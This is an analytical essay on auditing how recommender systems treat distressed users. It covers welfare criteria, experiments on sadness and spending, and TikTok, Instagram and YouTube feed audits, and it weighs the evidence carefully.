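In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a rule for judging what is better for a person that stays as close as possible to her own choices. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions under which she chooses, such as the time or the presentation of the options. Option $x$ is better for her than option $y$ if, across all the choices that count, she never picks $y$ when $x$ is available.

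This rule does not settle whether buying the blanket makes the user better or worse off. She prefers it to £20 at midnight and prefers the £20 on Sunday, so neither counts as better. If the app raised the price to £25 for users who had just deleted a photo, she would still buy the blanket, since it is worth £30 to her at midnight. But in any mood she would rather pay £20 than £25 for it, so the surcharge makes her worse off than the ordinary price does, and the auditor need not decide which mood to trust.

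To settle more cases, the auditor has to set some choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between, because she overlooked an option, forgot something relevant or wrongly predicted the consequences. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and are hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. They would therefore disregard choices made around those cues and follow choices made elsewhere, including commitments made in advance.

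If the app's countdown is fake and the same offer returns tomorrow, the user misunderstood her options, so her midnight choice doesn't count as evidence of what is better for her. A calm buyer's choice would be excluded for the same reason. To exclude her choice when the countdown is real, the auditor must show that sadness itself distorted her view of the options, which is much harder.

Sadness can change what is good for a person as well as how she chooses. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a state that changes what a meal is worth, and they allow that moods can work the same way. Their test is whether the condition would still matter if somebody else made the choice. A sad song may be worth more to a sad listener no matter who chooses it, and she hears it while she is still sad. But a blanket she orders at midnight doesn't arrive until Thursday. Her midnight valuation may be a fair estimate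 of what it will do for her if she is still low by then, but if the mood has passed, she has paid for comfort she no longer needs.

The economist George Loewenstein's research on "hot" and "cold" states addresses whether she could have foreseen this. A hot state is one of strong feeling or craving, such as pain, hunger or anger, and a cold state is one without it. People in a hot state tend to underestimate how much it affects them and assume their present wants will last. If the user expects to want the blanket just as much on Thursday, she has made the kind of forecasting error that Bernheim and Rangel would accept as grounds for setting her choice aside. An auditor would still need evidence that ordinary sadness, and not just craving or pain, causes such errors in shopping.

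People in a cold state can also misjudge how they feel in a hot one. *Hot-cold empathy gap*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, describes an experiment in which smokers predicted how much they would value smoking at a later session. Those who were in a cold state when they predicted underestimated it. A user who decides on Sunday that the blanket was a waste may similarly have forgotten how bad the night was. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, her Sunday choice would then be suspect too, and so might the judgement of a calm auditor.

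### Does the calm self know better?

The week after his father dies, a man spends £300 on a last-minute train ticket to see a brother he has been avoiding for years. Three months later, back in his routine, he thinks the trip was extravagant. His later judgment is not obviously clearer. He may have seen what mattered while he was grieving and lost sight of it again once he returned to his routine. An auditor who always accepts the judgment a user makes when calm will count a policy that showed him the ticket as harmful.

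In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object more generally to the way many behavioural economists treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, there may be no fact about what the user would want if she were not sad. Bernheim and Rangel concede part of the point. They say that some people trust a choice made at a distance because temptation is absent, while others trust one made in the moment because only then does a person properly appreciate the reward, and that patterns of choice cannot resolve this disagreement.

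*The econ within or the econ above* argues in reply that we can speak of purified preferences without a hidden agent if we rely on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). On this view, the auditor would look for conflicts among the things the user cares about. If she has told the app that she wants to clear her overdraft by June, buying the blanket conflicts with that goal. The man's ticket fits his lasting affection for his brother. But coherence alone will not always determine which attitude should give way, since the user could also restore coherence by dropping the goal.

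Whether a user is calm is also a separate question from whether she is mistaken. The grieving man knows what the ticket costs and what it is for, so he has made no mistake that would justify setting his choice aside. The user who believes a fake countdown has made one, even if she is calm. Bernheim and Rangel apply a similar thought to paralysing anxiety attacks. They would try to predict what someone who felt just as bad but could still think properly would choose, rather than what a calm person would choose, because a calm person does not have the suffering to deal with. For the blanket, the relevant comparison is with a clear-headed person as sad as the user, who might well buy it.

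These replies weaken the case for deferring to the user's calm judgment, but they don't defeat it. For most audits, her considered preference is still the best default, provided she takes the bad night into account, because it lets her rather than the operator decide whether she is better or worse off. If her calm and distressed choices conflict and the auditor can find no error in either, the auditor should report that her welfare is ambiguous.

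### Asking users in advance

Users could settle some of these conflicts if somebody asked them, on a good day, how they want to be treated on a bad one. One user might say that when she seems upset, she wants no countdown offers and wants to see messages from her sister first. She might also welcome a helpline number but find a breathing exercise annoying. Some platforms already let people give a simple instruction of this kind by adding break reminders to their own feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more users add these reminders as a platform pushes up engagement, the platform can infer that the extra engagement is making users worse off.

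Bernheim and Rangel caution that when people choose which of their choices should count, they are only making another choice, and they have to make it beforehand, at a distance from the experience. That choice can't prove that people judge better from a distance. In the case of addiction, Bernheim and Rangel trust advance commitments because they have separate evidence that choices made near drug cues are faulty.

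However, an advance instruction also has authority because the user consented to it. Even if she is no wiser on Sunday than at midnight, she made the rule and knows about it, so an operator that follows it is not secretly acting on her mood for its own benefit. Consent doesn't guarantee that the rule is good for her, so an auditor should record whether she asked for it separately from whether it helped her.

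The smokers' misjudgement suggests asking users soon after a low spell, because someone who has felt fine for months would have to guess what she wants when she is low. A user who recently had a bad week can look at what the app showed her then and say what she would have wanted instead. The operator can ask again during her next low spell and once more afterwards. If she gives the same answer in every mood, Bernheim and Rangel's rule supports it, and the operator doesn't need to favour what she says when calm.

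Some people want things that harm them even when they are calm. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender that can infer that a user has an eating disorder may, or even must, refuse to show her the dieting videos she wants, if research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. She may ask for those videos even on her best days, in which case an instruction she gave in advance would not protect her. An objective list of what is good for people can usefully limit what the operator does at her request, at least where the danger to health is grave and the evidence is good.

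To follow an instruction about low moods, the app must work out when the user is low, which she may consider private. She could instead ask for no offers after eleven at night, which the app can follow without tracking her mood.

It is harder to know what the app should do if she tries to cancel the rule at midnight. If it lets her cancel at once, the rule may fail on the very night she wrote it for. If it refuses, it puts the decision she made while calm above what she wants now. A delay until morning would hardly affect the blanket buyer, but the grieving man might miss his train.

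## What does distress do to what people choose and buy?

The blanket buyer's valuations, £12 on an ordinary day and £30 at midnight, were invented. Psychologists have measured how much sadness changes such valuations by showing people a sad film and then offering them something for sale. In the two larger experiments, sad people valued the item 20% to 30% more highly than others did, much less than the 150% increase in the blanket example.

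### What sad people will pay

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) describes an experiment on 199 people, most of them students at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, each person watched a film clip of about four minutes. The sadness group saw the death of a boy's mentor, the disgust group saw a man use a filthy toilet, and the neutral group saw fish on the Great Barrier Reef. The sadness and disgust groups then wrote about how they would feel in the situation they had watched, while the neutral group wrote about their daily activities.

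In the second study, half the participants already had a set of highlighter pens and chose, on each of 28 lines, between keeping the pens and selling them for a sum between $0.50 and $14. The other half chose between receiving the pens and receiving the cash. One line, picked at random, then counted for real, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

In the neutral group, people without the pens valued them at $3.70 on average. Sad people without the pens valued them more highly, and sad people who already owned them would sell them for less than neutral owners would. Lerner and colleagues explain both results by the feelings of loss and helplessness that come with sadness, which make people want to change their circumstances, whether by acquiring something or by getting rid of it. Disgust lowered the value people put on the pens, whether or not they owned them. Older theories held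 that a bad mood makes everything seem less valuable, which fits the disgusted group but not the sad people without pens.

Nobody in that experiment spent their own money. In *Misery is not Miserly*, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008) put the rise in that earlier study at 30%. For their own experiment, they paid 33 people $10 each and let them spend it on an insulated water bottle. Sad participants were willing to pay $2.11 on average and neutral ones $0.56. The difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread within the groups, gives an effect size ($d$) of 1.41, which is very large. But the analysis covered only 31 people, after the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the task, and a rough 95% confidence interval for $d$ runs from 0.6 to 2.2.

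Cryder and colleagues also found that sadness raised prices only among people who often wrote "I", "me", "my" and "myself" in their essays, a sign of self-focus. This would matter to an auditor because it suggests that only some sad users are susceptible. However, the sad group wrote about how a death would affect them, which invites more of these words than the other group's topic, their day. The pattern remained when the researchers used people's own ratings of their sadness instead of their assigned group, which partly addresses this problem, but 31 people are too few to settle who is susceptible.

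*The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) is the best replication of the 2004 study. The researchers showed 111 undergraduates either a sad film or a nature documentary, both different from those used in 2004, then had them choose between a water bottle and cash. Sad participants valued the bottle at $6.42 and neutral ones at $5.35 ($d$ = 0.40). Combining the two studies gave a $d$ of 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.77, but a more conservative method of combining them fell just short of statistical significance.

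Garg and colleagues conclude that misery is "robustly" not miserly, which is too strong a claim for two modest experiments. A study needs about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, and the original had about 33. Small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. In the replication, half the participants had popcorn and a drink during the film because the researchers expected a treat to weaken the effect of sadness, but it made no significant difference. Among those without popcorn, whose situation was closest to the original, sadness raised the price by only $0.61, for a $d$ of roughly 0.2. Lerner is an author of all three papers. Garg and colleagues themselves call for larger replications across several laboratories, with participants other than North American students.

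The disgust result has held up less well. The supplement to a later replication, also titled *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, reports no effect of disgust on prices. In that study, the wish to change one's circumstances correlated about as strongly with disgust (0.51) as with sadness (0.48). If disgust produces the same wish without the same effect on prices, the wish may not be what makes sad people pay more.

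### From higher prices to extra sales

An app with a fixed price gains nothing when a user values an item more highly, unless her valuation rises above that price. We can roughly estimate how often this happens if we assume that people's valuations follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Garg and colleagues measured, and that everyone buys when the item is worth more to them than it costs.

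| Price of the bottle | Neutral people who buy | Sad people who buy | Extra buyers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 89% | 95% | 6 |
| $5 | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| $9 | 9% | 17% | 8 |
| $12 | 1% | 2% | 1 |

These marginal purchases are most common when the price is near what a typical person would pay. Even then, 55 of the 70 sad buyers at $5 would have bought the bottle in a neutral mood, so an auditor who attributed all 70 sales to sadness would overstate its effect more than fourfold. At $9, fewer sad people buy, but almost half of those buyers would not have bought in a neutral mood. These numbers are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold, which is less certain because the students were giving up a cash offer rather than their own money.

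### Wanting money now

Sadness may also make people less willing to wait. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber ran three experiments in which people chose between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the median neutral participant. On these figures, if a neutral person would accept £80 today instead of £100 in three months, a sad person would accept about £53 to £70. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones.

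The third experiment distinguished two kinds of impatience. Economists often write the present value of an amount $x$ that arrives after a delay $t$ as

$$V=\beta\,\delta^{t}x,$$

where $\delta$ is a steady discount for each day of waiting and $\beta$ is a single penalty on anything that does not arrive at once. Sadness lowered $\beta$, which means that people put extra weight on having something immediately. It did not make them more impatient about delays in general.

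The experiments concerned sums of money, so applying them to shopping is extrapolation. If the effect does carry over, a sad user would be more susceptible to coins in a game, which arrive at once, than to a blanket that takes days to arrive. Credit should be riskier than either, since the goods come first and the bill later. The effect of a countdown is harder to predict, because it makes the decision urgent without making the blanket arrive sooner.

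### Whether shopping helps

Shopping may also relieve sadness. Rick, Pereira and Burson (2014), in *The benefits of retail therapy*, note that earlier evidence came from surveys and diaries. In one diary study, most participants felt good about the last thing they had bought to cheer themselves up. But sadness also fades with time, and shops are distracting, so Rick and colleagues ran three experiments to separate these explanations.

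In the first experiment, 100 adults watched the same death scene that Lerner and colleagues had used and then saw twelve products. Half picked four they would hypothetically buy, and the other half picked the four most useful for travelling. Both tasks took about a minute. Afterwards, those who chose what to buy were 2.9 points sadder than before the film on a 100-point scale, while the others were 8.1 points sadder. The difference between the groups corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.4.

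The second experiment used real goods. 147 students could spend $5 on pens, highlighters or sticky notes, or take $1 in cash instead. Everyone received what they chose, but a computer told some students that their choice had decided the outcome and told the rest that it had ignored their choice and picked at random. Sad students who thought they had been in control ended 2.3 points less sad than they started, while those who thought the computer had picked ended 3.7 points sadder. The third experiment involved no shopping. Sad students who recalled a time when they had controlled an important situation ended up about 9 points less sad than those who recalled a time when they had not.

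Rick and colleagues conclude that choosing restores a sense of control, which sadness takes away. Their results support this fairly well but do not show that spending money helps. In the first experiment, the relief came from a pretend basket, and in the second, the researchers grouped people who took the dollar with those who bought something. The University of Michigan's *Feeling down* describes another study, in which 45 women watched a bullying scene and could then buy a snack. The women chose whether to buy, so any difference between buyers and non-buyers could have existed beforehand.

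All these studies measured mood within minutes. Rick and colleagues leave open whether debt could later take away the control that shopping had restored. That is the main question for the blanket buyer, who is deep in her overdraft.

Choosing may even weaken the urge to consume. Garg and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Garg and Lerner in which sad people usually ate more comfort food, but less so when the researchers first gave them an active choice. A single countdown offer gives a sad user little to choose from and little control over when to decide. On this theory, a shop that let her browse and save things for later would improve her mood more than the countdown offer would.

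### What people read when they feel low

Many mood-dependent recommendations are for things to read or watch, and the evidence on these concerns mood more directly. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports four studies with 1,145 participants in total. In the first, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days and then submitted their browsing history. In the second, 447 people browsed for 30 minutes on one day. The researchers scored the text of each page for positive and negative language and compared the scores with questionnaires about participants' mental health.

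People who read more negative pages reported worse symptoms, but the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.14, so negativity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. It was related about equally to all three groups of symptoms measured: anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts. Results for positive language were less consistent. Kelly and Sharot suspect that the true relationship with symptoms is stronger, because people who know they must submit their history may browse differently.

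Within a session, people who started in a worse mood also read more negative pages, and people who read more negative pages were in a worse mood afterwards, even allowing for how they had felt at the start. These are correlations, and something else, such as bad news at lunchtime, could cause both the reading and the mood. In the third study, Kelly and Sharot therefore changed which pages people browsed and measured their mood, and also changed people's mood and measured their browsing. They conclude that each affects the other.

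The loop works as follows. Let $x_t$ be how far below her usual mood a user is at the start of session $t$, and let $n_t$ be how negative her reading is. If low mood makes her reading more negative by a factor $\alpha$, and negative reading lowers her mood by a factor $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ for impatience), then

$$n_t=\alpha x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=\rho x_t+\beta n_t=(\rho+\alpha\beta)\,x_t,$$

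where $\rho$ is the share of her low mood that would have lasted until the next session anyway. She recovers more slowly whenever $\alpha\beta$ is positive, but she spirals downwards only if $\rho+\alpha\beta$ is greater than 1.

In the second study, both factors were a little under 0.1 in standard deviations, so $\alpha\beta$ was about 0.009, even if we treat the correlations as wholly causal. If half of a low mood would normally last until the next session, the loop raises that to 51%, a small effect over half an hour of ordinary browsing. A recommender could strengthen the loop by raising $\alpha$. If a feed responds to one gloomy click with ten more gloomy videos, what the user sees depends much more on her mood than it would through her own searches.

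Sharot told MIT News that people's symptoms become worse after they browse negative content. However, the experiment tested mood, which can worsen after reading without the illness getting worse.

In the last study, Kelly and Sharot tried to weaken the loop by adding labels such as "feel better" or "feel worse" beside search results, according to *How Online Browsing Shapes*, an article on a psychiatry website. People who saw the labels browsed much less negative content and reported a better mood afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from suggestion, since reading "feel better" next to a link can lead people to expect, and so report, a better mood. But the change in browsing does not depend on self-reported mood, and it suggests that many people did not want the gloomy pages enough to choose them once warned.

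The same correlations show that an app can learn little about somebody's mood from the tone of what they read. If mood and tone both follow bell curves, the correlation of about 0.1 in the second study means that roughly 53% of people in a below-average mood read more negatively than average, compared with 47% of people in an above-average mood. An app that treated negative reading as a sign of distress would be wrong almost as often as right. Some platforms will do better because they combine many signals, but an auditor should ask for proof of this.

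### Anger, anxiety, boredom and loneliness

"Distress" covers emotions that affect people's choices differently. Lerner and colleagues build on research that links fear to seeing a situation as uncertain and outside one's control, and anger to seeing it as certain and controllable. Frightened people judge risks to be greater and make safer choices, while angry people judge risks to be smaller and make riskier choices. If these findings carry over to shopping, a frightened user would be easy to persuade to buy insurance or a burglar alarm, and an angry user would be easy to persuade to place a bet.

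Rick and colleagues found a similar difference in what relieves each feeling. In both experiments that compared sadness and anger, restoring people's sense of control relieved sadness but left anger about as strong. The researchers' explanation is that angry people blame other people, and choosing their own pens doesn't change how others behave. In the shopping experiment, 74% of angry students and 62% of sad ones bought something, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had no neutral group, so we cannot tell whether either emotion increased sales.

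None of these experiments made people bored or lonely. A bored user may watch more videos because she has time and wants entertainment, which doesn't show that her judgement is impaired. A lonely user wants company. Rick and colleagues suggest that contact with other people might be one reason shopping cheers people up, but they deliberately left it out of their experiments, and shopping apps mostly lack it too. Using the sadness research to predict what lonely people will buy, or to show that they are easy to exploit, is therefore guesswork.

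### People in a mental-health crisis

A four-minute film causes mild distress. In the replication, people who saw the sad film rated their sadness at 4.4 out of 8, and their lives were otherwise unchanged. Someone in a crisis, by contrast, may be ill for weeks, sleepless and short of money.

The evidence on how people spend when mentally unwell is mostly self-report. In 2016 the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, surveyed nearly 5,500 people who had experienced mental health problems, and more than nine in ten said they spent more than usual when unwell. People who chose to answer a survey on this subject probably included many with bad experiences to describe, and people remember sprees better than ordinary spending. Some of the spending will also have happened during mania, when a person may feel wonderful rather than distressed. The survey is good evidence that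 overspending in a crisis is common among people who have had one, but it doesn't show how much they would have spent otherwise.

Lerner and colleagues cite clinical studies of compulsive shoppers, who tend to be depressed, to feel better when they shop, and to shop less when they take antidepressants. These findings fit the idea that low mood drives some people's purchases. They also suggest that a small average effect of mood on buying may hide a large effect in a minority of people.

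### What an auditor may assume

An auditor can reasonably start by assuming that sadness makes people somewhat more willing to pay for ordinary, inexpensive things, though the effect is likely anywhere from very small to moderate. The evidence does not support the same assumption for distress in general, and it suggests that disgust lowers what people will pay or has no effect. The auditor has no comparable experiments to rely on for more expensive purchases, subscriptions or credit.

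Even the price experiments on sadness offered one product at a time, so they cannot show whether sadness gives countdown offers a larger advantage over ordinary items. A larger advantage would make the imaginary app change its recommendations, but only the platform's own records can establish whether it exists.

Paying more when sad doesn't prove impaired judgement either. Psychologists regard the effect as an error because sadness about a film shouldn't affect what pens are worth. But a sad person who buys a blanket may need comfort, and none of the price experiments asked people a week later whether they were glad they had bought the item.

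An operator might cite Rick and colleagues to claim that its late-night offers comfort sad users. Their first experiment suggests that the operator could test this by letting some of those users fill a basket and delaying their payment until morning. If they feel as much better that night as the users who paid, the sale did not provide the comfort, and the operator needs another justification for the sale.

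## What have audits found that distressed users are shown?

In the experiments on sadness and spending, the researchers chose what to put on sale. On a platform, a recommender selects what users see, so what a distressed user watches or buys also depends on what she is shown. Auditors have studied this mainly for videos and posts, and mainly on TikTok, where the recommender fills the "For You" page. Some auditors run simulated users, and others collect real people's feeds.

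### Thirty new accounts on TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), the most tightly controlled audit, tested whether TikTok distinguishes users who express distress from users who look for help. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, created 30 accounts with no history and ran them for seven days in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Every account watched 14 of the resulting videos for 10 to 15 seconds each.

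After that, the accounts scrolled through 40 videos a day on the For You page. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified in real time whether each video concerned mental health. The accounts never liked or followed anything, so watch time was the only feedback TikTok received from them. Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and everything else for about 7. Avoidant accounts did the reverse. Passive accounts watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds. The two kinds of search and three ways of watching made six groups of five accounts, which together saw 8,727 videos.

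| How the account watched | Search on day one | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% |

What an account watched mattered far more than what it had searched for. Engaged accounts got the same amount of mental-health content whether they had expressed distress or asked for help. But those that had asked for help saw more supportive videos, such as professional advice and coping strategies, than harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress saw more harmful ones. Harmful videos kept appearing in every group.

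"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here, covering suicide and self-harm, misinformation, misleading checklists for self-diagnosis, and "toxic positivity", meaning videos that dismiss real distress with upbeat messages. Toxic positivity and self-diagnosis made up the largest shares. Videos about suicide or self-harm were somewhat less common, but some appeared under every viewing pattern tested.

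### How far to trust the labels

These percentages depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels. To check them, a person labelled 100 of the videos independently. Jamie and colleagues report the agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged videos that deserved the flag) and recall $R$ (the share of deserving videos that got one):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score was 77% for spotting mental-health content, 65% for harmful content and 64% for supportive content. Jamie and colleagues argue that moderate errors should not distort comparisons between groups, because the same model labelled all of them. That is reasonable for the gap between 45% and 12%, but less convincing for the difference between harmful and supportive videos. If the model tends to mislabel sad confessions as harmful, accounts that searched for distress will look worse off simply because they get more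 confessions.

The errors also weaken the claim that avoidance never fully removes mental-health content from the feed. For this content, the model's recall was 100% but its precision was only 63%. It flagged about 25% of all videos, so roughly 16% of all videos were correctly flagged as mental-health content and 9% were flagged wrongly. Since about 84% of videos were on other subjects, the false-alarm rate was about 11%. At that rate, the model would flag about 11% of a feed with no mental-health videos, almost exactly the share it flagged for the avoidant accounts. The same correction still leaves the engaged accounts at a little under 40%. This estimate is rough because it relies on 100 videos and assumes that false alarms were equally common in every feed. Still, the audit provides good evidence that lingering on mental-health videos fills a feed with them, and much weaker evidence that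 a single search has a lasting effect.

All 30 accounts searched for mental-health content, so we can't tell from the audit how much of it an ordinary new user would get. An account that searched for something neutral, such as pasta recipes, would have helped to answer this. Jamie and colleagues add that four search phrases may not capture what real users intend, that nobody watches every video for at least seven seconds, and that results from a week with new accounts may not apply to long-standing ones.

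### Does mental-health content stick?

An account that lingers on taco videos will also get more of them, so an auditor has to compare topics to show that TikTok treats mental-health content differently. The Washington Post did this with the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users, which contained 14.8 million videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) explains the method. For each video, the Post counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were on the same topic. It then averaged the change separately for videos users had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped.

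Users had to skip an average of 1.3 videos to undo the effect of watching one about cats or politics, and 2.2 to undo the effect of watching one about mental health. TikTok said the method was incomplete and did not reflect how its recommendations work.

These records of real behaviour are realistic but hard to interpret. Someone who watches a video about depression to the end may be starting a bad evening and go on to watch five more, and the rise in such videos would then reflect all six views. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a related project, suggests that the topic may persist in feeds because people want it only sometimes. In that case, a skip gives the recommender little information, because the same person may want the topic again tomorrow.

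One of the users, Amy Russell, learned about ADHD from TikTok and then got a diagnosis and treatment that she says changed her life. Now she can't get rid of the videos, which have become stranger and less trustworthy. TikTok's tendency to repeat a topic may have helped her at first and annoyed her later. Her case also shows that "mental-health content" includes a lot that is unrelated to distress.

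For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds in France, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. Within 20 minutes, mental-health videos filled almost all of each feed. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours.

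The organisation's technical partners then copied parts of one account's history onto ten new accounts and compared these accounts with others that had watched only harmless videos. They collected the next 201 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok further signals. When watched sad videos made up 4.9% of an account's history, almost 13% of its new recommendations were sad videos. That share rose to 16% when watched sad videos made up 7.6% of the history.

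The jump from 4.9% to 13% is weaker evidence of amplification than Amnesty International suggests. The original account had skipped everything unrelated to sadness or mental health, so sad videos made up far more than 4.9% of what it watched, and TikTok's recommender learns mainly from what accounts watch. The rise from 13% to 16% is better evidence that the feed responds to viewing. Videos about self-harm also became more common as the account watched more of them, though less steeply. Amnesty International acknowledges that 12 automated accounts are a small sample.

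### Meta's study of dissatisfied teenagers

Meta can study real users and ask them how they feel. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report from October 2025, describes an internal study that the company never meant to publish. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

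The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. These made up 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, compared with 3.3% for everyone else. A wider group of sensitive posts, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what those teenagers saw and 13.6% of what everyone else saw. Instagram's rules allowed most of this material, and the company's existing screening tools, built to catch violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts.

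Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, found its method robust and said the study supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, since teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking out such posts. A Meta spokesperson said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

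The researchers were right to be cautious, because Meta measured both the feelings and the posts without changing either. The survey also asked how teenagers felt *after* using Instagram, so the posts may have caused the dissatisfaction that the researchers used to group the teenagers. And the study compared different teenagers, not the same teenager on good and bad days. A policy could produce the same result by showing one teenager more of these posts than another every day, regardless of either one's mood.

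Research on eating disorders has the same limitation. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. According to the newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the feeds of people with eating disorders contained 335% more dieting videos and 146% more videos about appearance. These differences are very large, but the study compared people by diagnosis rather than by passing mood, and people with eating disorders may well watch dieting videos for longer.

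### Three explanations for the same gap

Suppose a 15-year-old gymnast often feels bad about her body and sees three times as many posts about thin bodies as her classmates do. The recommender may have shown her more of these posts because she pauses on them. She may have sought them out by searching for diets and following fitness models. Or her sport may explain both her distress and her feed, because coaches and teammates make her anxious about her weight and she follows gymnasts, who tend to be lean. Each of these would produce the gap that Meta found, and all three may be true at once.

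Asking users directly helps only a little. In the preprint *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% of users reported encountering content about bodies, diet or fitness without searching for it. They may be right about their searches, but few people think of a three-second pause on a video as a request for more.

Matched simulated users separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

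1. The auditor creates accounts with the same age, country, type of device and history. No coach or sport lies behind any of them, so a common cause cannot explain a difference between their feeds.
2. Some accounts then send a signal of distress, such as a search about loneliness, and others send a neutral one. All of them follow the same rule for watching. A difference between their feeds is the system's response to the signal.
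3. In another comparison, the accounts send the same signal but watch differently. A difference now comes from the system's response to the user's own behaviour.
4. The auditor repeats each comparison many times, because two identical accounts do not get identical feeds.

The UCLA audit completed the third step. Its engaged and avoidant accounts had made the same searches, so the gap of more than 30 points between them came only from how long they watched videos. A user's feed can therefore fill with mental-health videos even if they never search for them again.

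An older audit shows that the recommender is not always the main cause. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), the researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real YouTube users, many of whom watched far-right videos. Four simulated users each watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One of them went on copying that person for another 60 videos, while the other three simply followed YouTube's suggestions by fixed rules. For a measure $y$ of how partisan the later videos were,

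$$y_{\text{preference}} = y_{\text{real user}} - y_{\text{suggestions only}}.$$

On average, users watched more partisan material than they would have by following the suggestions, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. If anything, the recommender was moderating what these viewers watched. When a simulated far-right viewer switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

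These results concern politics on YouTube and may not hold for sadness on TikTok, but the method would transfer easily. An auditor could copy the histories of people who had recently felt low and compare what they went on to watch with what the recommender alone would have served them. If the suggestions were gloomier than the people's own choices, the recommender would be steering them toward gloomier videos; if the suggestions were less gloomy, it would be doing the opposite, even if the feed still looked bleak.

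Simulated users can show how a system responds to lingering, but the gap between what distressed and calm people are shown also depends on how much more often distressed people linger, which can only be measured in real people. If mental-health content makes up 45% of what is shown to users who linger and 12% for those who don't, as in the TikTok audit, and if 60% of distressed people and 40% of calm people linger (both rates are invented), the gap would be 33 × 0.2, or about 6.6 percentage points. Because the gap is the product of these two differences, it can't be divided into a part caused by the user and a part caused by the algorithm. It is more useful for an auditor to know that the operator can change how the system responds to lingering, while a user may not be able to stop lingering on a bad night.

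### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user has no welfare, so a countdown offer can't comfort it or push it into an overdraft. It can't regret a purchase, and it makes one only if the auditor programs it to, so it provides no evidence about marginal purchases. An objective list is the only one of the four standards of welfare that can be applied to its feed, and it can be used only to judge the videos, not their effects. The labels "supportive" and "potentially harmful" in the TikTok audit are judgements of this kind.

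Labels such as "recovery" can be misleading. In *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), half of 250 TikTok posts with eating disorder recovery hashtags also contained elements that encourage eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. The researchers then examined the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders. Those who received more recovery videos also received many more videos promoting eating disorders (rank correlation 0.91, or 0.81 after adjusting for how much TikTok they watched overall). Seeing more recovery videos was not associated with symptom severity, though the study was too small to detect modest effects. An auditor who counted recovery videos as help would probably have overestimated how well TikTok was serving these users.

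Some developers try to build feelings into the simulation. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, give each simulated user a number between 0 and 1 for emotional satisfaction, $E_t$. After every item it moves part of the way towards a target $E_t^*$, which depends on features of the item such as how well it fits the user's tastes:

$$E_{t+1}=E_t+0.35\,(E_t^*-E_t).$$

Zhang and colleagues state that they have not validated these numbers against real people's psychological states. The tool may still help a company predict clicks. But a rise in its satisfaction scores under a new policy shows only that the policy does better on a formula the tool's developers chose, so an operator should not present the scores as evidence that distressed people feel better.

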